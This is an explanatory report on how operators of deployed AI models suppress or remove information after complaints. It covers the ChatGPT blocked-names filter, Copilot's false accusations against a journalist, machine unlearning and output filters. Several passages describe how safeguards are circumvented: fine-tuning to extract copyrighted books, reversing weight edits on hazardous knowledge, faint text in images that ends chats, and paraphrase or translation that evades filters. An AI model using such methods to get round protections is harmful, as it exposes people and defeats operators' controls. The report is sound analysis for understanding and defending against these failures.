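# Temporary suppression and verified removal of information in deployed AI models

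## What has to change before a deployed model stops repeating something?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a fragment at a time, estimating at each step which fragment is likely to come next. Its estimates depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training software runs the model on a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction. The weights end up storing some of that text, which the model can then reproduce exactly or almost exactly. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term "extraction" for getting a model to output memorised text.

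Almost everyone uses a model through software run by its operator, the company that offers it to the public. This software searches the web, keeps notes about users, and checks what goes in and out of the model. When the system gives out a home address, a false accusation, a chapter of a novel or advice on making a weapon, someone may demand that it stop. The operator can then try to suppress the information or remove it. *Suppression* stops the system from showing the information, though the model may still contain it. *Removal* changes the model's weights to exactly or nearly what they would be if it had never trained on the data. An operator may also suppress something as an *interim measure* until a more lasting remedy is ready.

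### One question, and where its answer may come from

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. With help from noyb, a European digital-rights group, he filed a complaint against OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, under the accuracy principle of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some details in the reply were accurate, and Holmen found the age gap between his sons roughly right, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. His home town was also correct, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that how the story arose remains unclear.

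The answer to a question like his can come from several points in the system. An input filter may block the question when it arrives. If not, the system adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) before passing the question to the model.

Next the system may search the web or a store of documents and place what it finds in the model's context, the text the model works from while it answers. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical document store, in which the system cuts documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers for matching by meaning, files those lists in an index, and may keep recent results or finished answers in a cache. Deleting the original document leaves the later copies in place until someone clears them too.

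Retrieval can also keep a model from repeating a bad answer. According to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the murder story stopped appearing once ChatGPT had access to the web, and noyb credited the search. The group still suspected that the information behind the story remained in the training data. OpenAI also pointed to online search in a statement in Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. But the company told the BBC that it had updated its models as well, so an outsider cannot tell how much search and the updates each contributed.

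A model can also repeat information from stored memory, since many assistants keep records of past conversations and summaries of them. Xu and colleagues give the example of an old address that passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached reply. They call it "split forgetting" when information is deleted in one place but survives in another. They also describe an audit in which researchers planted invented strings in 50 conversation histories, deleted the raw records, and then probed the assistant. Where summaries of the key facts survived, the extraction score in the worst-affected layer of memory was still 0.20 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. Regenerating the summaries roughly halved those scores. Purging both layers reduced them to zero, though the researchers did not test whether later use of the system could bring the strings back.

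A model's weights affect its output whether or not the system looks anything up. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion weights, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. It completed 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest model they tested from the same family, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7%. Most of what a model holds about a person is less literal than these exact matches. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, describes it as a statistical association between a subject, a property and a value, with no underlying stored document or web address. The model may get the value wrong for people who seldom appear in the training data.

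The remaining source is that filling-in, which is a guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because he was born in the autumn.

The draft answer, wherever it came from, may also have to pass an output filter, a check outside the model that can block or rewrite the answer before the user sees it. A false sentence about Holmen looks the same to the user whether it came from a web page, a summary, the model's weights or a guess, but each source needs a different fix.

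### Why deletion is the wrong picture

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by some three dozen computer scientists and lawyers, gives the fullest treatment of the distinction between removal and suppression. It starts from machine unlearning, a research field that grew up around the GDPR's right to erasure. Researchers in the field first aimed to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model without training a new one. With chatbots and image generators, they also began trying to keep certain content out of a model's output. Bogen and colleagues argue that people who treat these two aims as one expect things of unlearning that it cannot deliver.

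One of their central points is that a model is unlike a database, where an administrator can find a row and delete it. Nobody can cleanly locate one training document in a model's weights, because training spreads the document's effect over numbers that the model also uses for everything else it does. A developer can instead delete the document from the training *dataset* and train a new model on the remainder, which is why retraining serves as the reference standard for removal. Even retraining reaches only what Bogen and colleagues call observed information, meaning data that the training text contained, and not latent information, which a model can derive from that data. Gray and Smith (2025) give an example in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators. A dataset contains one sentence about Lucy going to John's house on Saturday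 and another about John's house being in Washington. No sentence places Lucy in Washington, so a search for that fact finds nothing to delete.

Removing information from the training data also does not guarantee that the model will never output it. A model retrained without any document containing a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, and may generate that one. Similarly, if a developer deletes all of a person's records but the data still covers many similar people, a user who supplies the person's address and demographic details may get back a correct inference about that person's health. Bogen and colleagues also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can draw a recognisable one because the set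 included people's own photographs, from Disney World for instance.

Apart from that example, the argument relies on how training works, not on measurements. It does not show how often a retrained model would regenerate a deleted fact, and Bogen and colleagues grant that removal may well make this less likely. It does show that suppressing output and removing data are separate aims, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. Hiding the output does not address a person's objection that a company used their data without consent, and a new model trained without the data may still expose someone who objects to exposure. The aims can also conflict, since a filter that blocks a phone number may need to keep a copy of the number.

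### The remedies, from the outside in

The remedies alter different parts of the system. An output filter inspects the model's answers without changing the model. A retrieval blocklist prevents the system from fetching certain sources or documents for the model, so it affects only answers that depend on them. Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs, but not its weights. All three are forms of suppression, because turning them off restores the original model's behavior.

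Other remedies change the weights. An edit can target a single association, such as the one between a person and a birthplace. Approximate unlearning briefly trains the existing model further to imitate removal without starting again. It usually uses a forget set, the data the model should lose, and a retain set, the data on which its performance should not drop. Experiments are needed to determine whether either method removes information or only hides it. Retraining discards the old weights and starts again on a dataset without the offending material.

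In July 2025, four academics at a meeting summarised by Gray and Smith agreed that developers mostly responded to such demands with filters and did not yet routinely use retraining or approximate unlearning. They attributed this to cost, the difficulty of deciding what to delete, and damage to the model's other abilities. The panel was small and met well over a year ago, but its explanation makes economic sense, because a filter costs little to change and the demand usually concerns an output.

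### Four kinds of complaint

Removing a private fact is the closest case to deleting a database record, because a document containing the fact usually exists. Finding every instance is harder. Gray and Smith's panel pointed out that people write the same address in many ways, and that nobody has sorted training data by the person it concerns. Someone also has to decide what the request covers. For an image generator, a request to delete someone's pictures might cover only portraits, or family photographs too, or every street scene with that person in the background.

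With copyrighted text, the source is a known work, and software can search the dataset for passages from it. But copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas, and American courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the original. Bogen and colleagues say no program can make that judgement comprehensively. A remedy strict enough to stop every infringing paragraph will probably also stop some lawful parody and criticism.

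Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from the rest. A developer can remove a file that describes the structure of the smallpox virus from the training data. But high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and deleting it would ruin the model for ordinary purposes. Deleting training data also doesn't prevent someone who already has a hazardous document from pasting it in and asking for an explanation.

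False statements fit the idea of deletion worst, and Kalai and colleagues show why with some mathematics. Call the set of valid statements $V$ and the set of plausible errors $E$. Any language model can double as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test that classifier on an even mix of true statements and random errors, and call its misclassification rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

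$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after the first, main stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern. For each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and if the training data does not contain the date the classifier can do little better than chance. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ near one half, the bound on generated errors comes close to one. A related result concerns facts that the data mentions only once: if a fifth of all birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from that first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

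The theorem assumes error-free training data, so a model can produce a falsehood about a private citizen even if every document it trained on was true. In that case, there is no false document to delete. A model that always declined to answer would escape the bound, and later training can teach a model to decline more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. The story about Holmen may not have been a pure guess, but nobody can assume it had a source.

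### Who may try to get it back

How much a remedy has to achieve depends on who will test it. It helps to picture a ladder.

The lowest level is the ordinary user, who asks a plain question and takes the first answer. Harm can occur at this level without malice, as it did when Holmen typed his own name. Suppression that works on plain questions is enough for this user.

A persistent prompter has the same access as a casual user but tries other wordings, other languages or automated search. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) class both as "black-box" adversaries, who see only the model's inputs and outputs. They judge suppression sufficient against casual attempts but not systematic ones.

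A customer with more access can fine-tune the operator's model, which means training it further on data the customer chooses. Several companies sell this as a service without handing over the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

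Whoever holds the weights has the most access, and may have downloaded them lawfully. Bogen and colleagues note that an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, does not come with the developer's filters, so whoever runs it decides whether to add any. Edits to the weights do stay with the model, but Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers with full access brought an edited model's score on a test of hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the edit.

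Shankar and colleagues set out how deep a change would have to be to offer a meaningful defence against each kind of complaint. They distinguish between suppression, weakening the information inside the model, and "true forgetting", which is removal as defined above.

| Complaint | What the training data may hold | Who is likely to draw it out | Depth that Shankar and colleagues call for |
|---|---|---|---|
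| Private facts | The fact, in many wordings | Someone who knows the type of model and probes for traces of a person | Weakening inside the model |
| False statements | Possibly nothing | Ordinary users, by accident | Weakening inside the model |
| Copyrighted text | The work, perhaps in several copies | Anyone who can send prompts | Suppression |
| Dangerous knowledge | Some hazardous files and much harmless science | Anyone from a prompter to a holder of the weights | Removal |

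The copyright row looks too lenient. It holds for a service that offers only chat, but Liu and Mireshghallah's result means that an operator who also sells fine-tuning must account for customers whom ordinary suppression does not stop. The row for dangerous knowledge has a different problem. Shankar and colleagues say that no method they reviewed reliably achieves removal. They add that most published evaluations assume an adversary with only black-box access, so a report of success often covers just the bottom of the ladder.

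### The quarrel over the word "unlearning"

Researchers call nearly all of these remedies unlearning, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the term should be reserved for removal. Their definition begins with a training set $D$ and a precisely specified forget set $F$. Because training involves chance, retraining on the remaining data, $D \setminus F$, yields a distribution of possible models. A procedure counts as exact unlearning if the models it produces follow that same distribution, and as approximate unlearning if the distance between the two distributions stays within a stated tolerance. They would use other names for everything else, including lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling internal signals, editing facts, training the model to refuse, and filtering while the model runs.

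Yoon and colleagues' main complaint is that many papers promise deletion but measure whether the model fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question passes that test perfectly, while a model retrained without the data might still give a partly correct reply. They give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model "unlearn" it. The developer can easily block the original problems, but the data still influences the model if it remains better at mathematics than it would have been without that training.

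Other writers use "unlearning" broadly. *Forget Me Not?*, a law-review article on privacy by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, defines it as "selectively removing or suppressing" specific data. Gray and Smith found that experts disagreed, and that the stricter group counted changes to the weights as unlearning but not filters. Yoon and colleagues use a stricter definition still, under which a change to the weights counts only by comparison with a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues say the broad usage is common, but that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning.

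Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that it is enough for a system not to answer. They agree that this is often true when exposure is the only concern, and say that researchers should then present such work as output control. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models for comparison. They answer that researchers can name a substitute reference and say what it approximates.

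A harder objection is that retraining may not give the complainant what they want. The retrained model can still repeat a fact that appears elsewhere in the data, and it may invent more because it has lost the evidence that kept it accurate. Yoon and colleagues accept both consequences as part of what removal means. That is an uncomfortable answer for someone in Holmen's position, because perfectly removing his data could leave the model with even less information about him and just as likely to invent details.

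They are willing to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that authors add a qualifier and tie it to a stated guarantee. This settles most of the dispute among specialists. It is less help to a complainant told by letter that a company has "unlearned" their data, since in current usage the word could mean a new model or a filter on the old one.

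## What have companies done after a complaint, and did it last?

Companies have mostly responded to complaints by suppressing information, and they have seldom said what they suppressed. Most of the public record comes from complainants, journalists and users who tested the systems from outside, so they could see that an answer had changed but usually had to guess why.

### The names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

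In early 2023, ChatGPT was telling people that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and gave it 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

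According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, a commenter on that blog noticed about a month after Hood's threat that ChatGPT broke at the name "Brian Hood". Ars Technica's reporters ran into the same problem in mid-2023. The problem attracted little notice until 26 November 2024, when Reddit users began asking why "David Mayer" had the same effect. Within about a week, users and journalists had found six names that made ChatGPT show an error message and end the chat.

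| Name | Known history with ChatGPT | Latest dated report |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | False bribery story; threatened to sue in 2023 | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley, American law professor | False sexual harassment story; objected publicly in April 2023 | Blocked, April 2025 |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote in 2023 about using the GDPR to get his data deleted | Blocked, December 2024 |
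| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | No known complaint | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Faber, American news anchor | No known complaint | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | Unknown | Working again, December 2024 |

Ars Technica's tests pointed to a hard-coded filter that stops a model's response before it reaches the user. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, or in the Playground, a test site for developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), linking to the article on his blog, also stressed that the problem affected only the consumer apps. So OpenAI had not removed the names from its models, and probably had not removed the false stories either. The filter protected Hood from what ChatGPT's users might read about him, but it apparently did not cover apps that other companies had built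 on the same model.

Turley's complaint was much like Hood's. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had generated a false report that he was accused of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, while he was at a university where he had never taught. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, and Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, repeated the claim. He did not sue, and expected OpenAI to correct the problem. In a later column, *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that the company had never contacted him, and that for more than a year anyone who looked him up with ChatGPT had got an error. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT several times who Turley was and got only the error message. The group suspected political bias, but that would not explain most of the other names.

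Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain how the names got onto the list. Ars Technica thought complaints about false answers were the likely reason, but Techdirt objected that this was speculation. Complaints are a strong explanation in Hood's case, because OpenAI had agreed to a filter and the block appeared soon afterwards. They are a reasonable explanation for Turley and Scorza, who had both raised the matter in public. But ChatGPT handled Mark Walters's name normally, though he had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Journalists also considered whether the cause was a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI that cites both professors' work. In *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the suit, and none caused an error.

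An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times, for *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, that the company did not comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. That could explain Scorza's case, but it is an odd explanation for Zittrain's, since he said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him.

### How the block on "David Mayer" came off

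By Monday 2 December 2024, six days after the Reddit posts, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. Although the name already worked, OpenAI told The Guardian the next day, in a statement that Ars Technica quotes, that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake and that it was working on a fix. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* described the change as quiet. Turley wrote two weeks later that ChatGPT reportedly still refused the name, but Ars Technica and The New York Times had both found that it no longer did.

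OpenAI never said which David Mayer, if any, its tool was targeting. Some Reddit users concluded, without evidence, that it was a member of the Rothschild family. Others pointed to a theatre historian and professor in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias, and as a result the historian had payments blocked and travel disrupted in his last years. If he was the one targeted, he had been mistaken for someone else on a second list. OpenAI would not say whether there was any connection.

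The tool affected everyone with the name, whoever it was meant for. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class register that includes a David Mayer. The block also let outsiders interfere with other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing the name in faint lettering could end a session without the user knowing why. Ars Technica suggested that a website could similarly keep ChatGPT from processing its pages.

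The error message gave no reason, and when The New York Times later asked ChatGPT about the episode, the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and could normally mention any name. One would expect this from a filter outside the model, since the model has no record of what the filter does. Users found the block because it affected a common name and produced a visible error that anyone could reproduce. If ChatGPT had given a less detailed answer instead, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

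Publicity alone did not lift the other blocks. Articles about the "David Mayer" block also listed Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber, but those names went on producing errors. OpenAI described only the "David Mayer" block as a mistake, which suggests that it meant to keep the others. Zittrain had noticed the problem with his own name some time earlier but did not know the cause. Hood's block had been public knowledge for a year and a half through comments on one blog.

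### Three quiet days with Copilot

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist from Tübingen in Germany, typed his name and home town into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see how his articles were being received. Copilot described him as a child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and swindled widows. It also gave his address, his telephone number and directions to his home.

Bernklau had covered criminal trials for decades. The heise online article *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the descriptions belonged to defendants in cases he had reported on, and Copilot had applied them to him as the named author of the articles. The articles contained no errors to correct, and pointing users to them would not have undone the mistake.

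Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint, saying that no real person had made the statements. He also went to the Bavarian data protection office, which contacted Microsoft, and the claims disappeared. According to a translated transcript of a German television report, published by the video platform alugha, Copilot was producing the same stories again after three days.

Microsoft then seems to have taken a second measure. Bernklau told The Register, in remarks repeated by Futurism, that Microsoft had promised the data protection office it would delete the false content, and that the deletion had held for three days. He said Copilot now appeared to block his name completely, though the results had been changing daily and even hourly for three months. The evidence for this block is his own observation. When the television reporters asked Microsoft about the case, it referred them to its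 terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers.

It is unclear why the stories came back, and Microsoft did not say what it had changed. Bernd Korz, alugha's founder, said in the same broadcast that Copilot combines results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with a language model. If Microsoft had dealt only with particular answers or pages, a new search could have given the model material to repeat the mistake. A change to the model or the search index might also have undone the first fix. Either explanation would fit what Bernklau saw.

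In a short report for the German broadcaster DW, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, Ibrahim (2026) returned to the case in May and said that the journalist's attempt at legal action had initially failed. The narrower measure had lasted three days. The journalist, a retired reporter, had wanted to know how readers received his work, and he may have ended up with a chatbot that would not discuss him at all. The report does not mention whether Copilot still blocks his name.

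### Holmen's complaint after twenty months

As far as the record shows, OpenAI took no measure specific to Holmen. He put his question to ChatGPT in August 2024. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had run several searches that day, including one on his brother's name, and that ChatGPT had produced a number of different stories, all wrong. The group acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his sons. This makes the problem harder to diagnose, because an engineer who entered only the final question might get a different answer.

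Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. By then, ChatGPT had stopped producing the murder story after it gained web search, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing his complaint. Holmen seems to have benefited from an upgrade that OpenAI was making anyway, so his protection may depend on a feature that the company could change for unrelated reasons. The original conversation was still available when noyb filed.

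The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine and asks for an interim measure, a temporary limit on the processing of his data during the investigation. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a press release from the same day, says that nobody can be sure the output is gone for good unless OpenAI retrains the entire model, yet the complaint asks only for fine-tuning. The press release also objects to companies hiding false information while still processing it internally, which is what OpenAI would be doing if it carried out the temporary limit with the tools it had used for Turley.

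The case then moved from Norway to Ireland. noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real say over the model. The Norwegian authority sent updates in April and May 2025, but by 30 June the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb's case log has no later entry. It lists the complaint as pending one year and eight months after filing, which takes it to November 2026. It records no decision on the temporary limit, and a delay that long defeats most of the purpose of an interim measure.

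noyb's earlier complaint against OpenAI, about a public figure's date of birth, went much the same way. The group filed it in Austria on 29 April 2024. The Austrian authority first tried to bring about a settlement, then decided in September that the case was not its alone to handle. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a unit of the Irish commission, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending a year and seven months after filing.

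### Pulling a model, and pulling a label

A company can also remove a whole model from one of its products. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, found that Google's Gemma model invented allegations, with links to fake news articles, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported on 3 November that developers could still use the model through the API, and that Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions.

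Google quickly withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, which stopped casual visitors from getting the false story there. But Gemma is an open-weight model, so developers already had copies. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office dated 21 November 2025, quotes her reply to a letter from Google. By her account, Google had called such false stories unavoidable in language models and considered the withdrawal sufficient. She answered that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that developers had built it into hundreds of other tools, none of which the withdrawal affected.

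She is right about that, because closing a website does not affect files people have already downloaded. Her other main argument is weaker. She concludes that Google knew how to prevent invented allegations because Gemini, its consumer chatbot, did not make any when asked the same question. Google could evidently build a system that avoided this answer, but if it did so with search or a filter around the model, Gemma's weights would not include the fix.

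Google had used a different sort of stopgap ten years earlier, which shows how long a temporary fix can last. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts pictures by their content, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label, and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

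In January 2018 Tom Simonite tested Google Photos for Wired with some 40,000 pictures, many of them of animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it was still blocking the words. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill repeated the test for the New York Times in May 2023, almost eight years after the complaint. Google Photos still did not find gorillas, and neither did Apple's photo app. Google told them that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

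Google Photos was sorting images, not writing text, but similar incentives apply to text models. Removing the label took Google almost no effort and ended the embarrassment at once. Any attempt at a proper repair risked repeating the insult, while leaving the block in place only annoyed people with pictures of apes. The block also grew, from one word in 2015 to at least four by 2018. It could last without anyone at Google deciding to make it permanent, because no date had been set for removing it and nobody with influence was asking for the label back. ChatGPT's name filter looks similar in this respect, at least up to April 2025.

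### What someone who files a request can expect

Companies promise less in their published policies than the word "deletion" suggests. OpenAI's 2024 European privacy policy invited people to request a correction if ChatGPT gave false information about them. OpenAI warned that the models' technical complexity might make a correction impossible, and offered in that case to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's *output*. The request form asked for the prompts that produced the information, and OpenAI said it would weigh privacy against the public's interest in access to information.

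In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic promised to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in the answers of its chatbot, Claude, but warned that a correction might not be feasible. Google gave Gemini users a form to request correction of inaccurate personal data where their country's law provided for it. None of these policies committed a company to retraining a model at a person's request.

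noyb's complaint about the date of birth gives some idea of how such a request can turn out. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts, which would leave the false information in the system. heise online adds that, according to OpenAI, a block would affect everything about the person and not just the error. For someone whom ChatGPT calls a murderer, that may be a good bargain. For someone with a wrong birthday it is a poor one, and a public figure may well prefer the wrong birthday.

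Complainants also find it hard to learn what data a company holds about them. In June 2024, OpenAI answered the access request in that case, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In Holmen's case, noyb told the BBC that OpenAI did not respond to such requests. Without an answer, complainants can only keep asking the chatbot about themselves, as Bernklau did for three months.

All these procedures are for people who want a chatbot to say less about them or to say something different. Zittrain had the opposite problem, because chatbot output said too little about him. Turley ended up with the same problem. He had objected to a false story, but the true information about him disappeared too. He asks whether there should be a right to be known alongside the right to be forgotten, and adds that American law has no established precedent for a right to be known.

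## What does an output filter catch, and what gets past it?

An output filter compares the model's answer with something the operator has stored, such as a list of names, a protected book or a set of labelled examples. It catches only what it can recognise, and a model can usually express the same thing in many ways, some of which the filter may miss.

### Names and phrases

The simplest filter searches each answer for strings on a list, as ChatGPT's name filter apparently did. The list takes up almost no space, and a computer can check a page against thousands of names without a noticeable delay.

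Keyword search works very well on a favourable test. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to keep a model from answering questions about some of those authors. Keyword search blocked every question about two listed authors and 92% of questions about twenty, and it blocked none about anyone else. But nearly every TOFU question contains the name of exactly one author, and Thaker and colleagues do not expect keyword search to do so well elsewhere. Real people share names, as the David Mayers do, so a filter meant for one person can block answers about another. Real answers also leave names out, and a filter for "Brian Hood" would pass a false story about "the Australian mayor who went to prison for bribery".

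### Passages from a protected text

For a novel or a news article, the filter checks for overlap with the protected text, because there is no single phrase to search for. It stores every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the text and checks whether an answer contains any of them.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an early filter of this type, which blocked suggestions that matched roughly 150 characters of public code. GitHub kept the details secret, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter called MemFree, which checks text during generation. Each time the model picks a token, MemFree looks up the sequence formed by that token and the nine before it. If the sequence is in the store, MemFree blocks the token and the model picks another.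 A filter that checks only complete answers and has the model retry can get stuck, because a model that assigns very high probability to a memorised passage may produce it every time.

MemFree needs only one lookup per token, but the store it searches has to cover an enormous amount of text. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Adding a run of tokens switches on a few bits at positions calculated from the run, and a lookup checks whether all of a run's bits are on. The filter therefore never misses a run that was added, though it occasionally reports a match for one that wasn't. For an 800-gigabyte training collection, a filter holding every ten-token run took up 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only the repeated runs reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes. The smaller version works for famous texts, which models memorise because the data contains many copies,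 but it would not protect a private letter that appeared once.

The length of the run matters too. Short runs block common phrases, and long ones let memorised text through.

BloomScrub, a later design described in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), rewrites the answer. It stores runs of 25 characters and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. A language model then rewrites any quotation above a chosen length, and the filter checks the result again. If a long quotation remains after a set number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer, which guarantees that no quotation above the limit reaches the user. In a test with news articles, the longest stretch that any answer shared with the real text was 542 characters with no protection, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. The score for factual questions was 47.9%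 with no protection, 45.0% with MemFree and 47.8% with BloomScrub. Each round of rewriting requires another call to a language model, so BloomScrub is much slower than a lookup.

Rewriting an answer can help avoid copyright infringement because copyright does not protect facts, though a close paraphrase may still infringe. It does not protect someone whose home address is in the answer, because the reworded version still reveals the address.

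### How small changes defeat a match

If a model outputs a 100-word passage from its training data with every tenth word changed, no matching run is longer than nine words. A filter that looks for ten matching words in a row finds nothing, although 90 of the 100 words are the original author's.

Ippolito and colleagues found that models alter memorised text without being asked. When MemFree barred an exact copy, the models misspelled words, changed punctuation and spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", but a human reader would still have called the result a copy. Copilot got past its own filter in similar ways. It also reproduced a well-known function in full when the surrounding code used French variable names, because it used those names in the memorised code and the text no longer matched the original. When the researchers counted near-copies as well as exact ones, they measured more memorised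 text, up to twice as much. A full translation is even harder for such a filter to catch, because it may share no run of words with the original.

Facts about people depend even less on wording. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of the originals and could still extract personal details, with 89% accuracy in one test. A filter that checked only for the original sentences would have had little to match.

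Some filters try to compare meanings. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe one in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, and class it as suppression. It looks up the protected material during generation and blocks words in the answer that match it in meaning.

### Personal details of any kind

A filter can also look for a type of information instead of particular words. Email addresses and telephone numbers follow patterns that a short program can describe. For names and street addresses, operators can use named entity recognition, in which a small model labels stretches of text as people, places, organisations and so on. The filter then masks the labelled parts or replaces them with placeholders. It has to store the patterns and the small model, but not a list of people. The delay is the time the small model takes to read the answer. CNIL, the French data protection authority, prefers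 general rules like these to a list of names in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026).

The main advantage of these filters is that they cover people who have never complained, but this also causes most of their mistakes. They hide a restaurant's telephone number or a minister's name even when the user has asked for it. They can also miss someone whom the answer identifies only by job and village. They cannot tell true from false, so a filter could have helped Holmen only by suppressing the whole answer.

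### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, the developer collects examples of text to block and text to allow, trains a model on them to score new text, and picks a threshold above which the filter acts. The filter stores the classifier's weights, which may form one small layer on top of an existing model or a separate model with several billion parameters.

Thaker and colleagues trained such a layer for TOFU on a single graphics processor. It blocked 97–99% of questions about the listed authors and let the model answer 93–99% of the others correctly. GPT-4 also did well when simply asked whether an answer concerned anyone on the list. The small Llama 2 model worked with a list of two names, but with ten it blocked so much that users got correct answers to only 9.9% of the harmless questions.

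Translating the questions exposes a weakness that scores like these don't show. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, compared a trained classifier with their own two-stage filter. The first stage uses a multilingual model to convert a question into numbers that represent its meaning, then measures how close the question is to the protected topics. If it is close, a language model reads short written rules about those topics and decides whether to refuse. The table gives the share of questions about two protected authors that each filter refused.

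| Form of the question | Trained classifier | Pan and Wang's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100% | 97.5% |
| English paraphrase | 95% | 95% |
| French | 80% | 97.5% |
| Portuguese | 32.5% | 95% |
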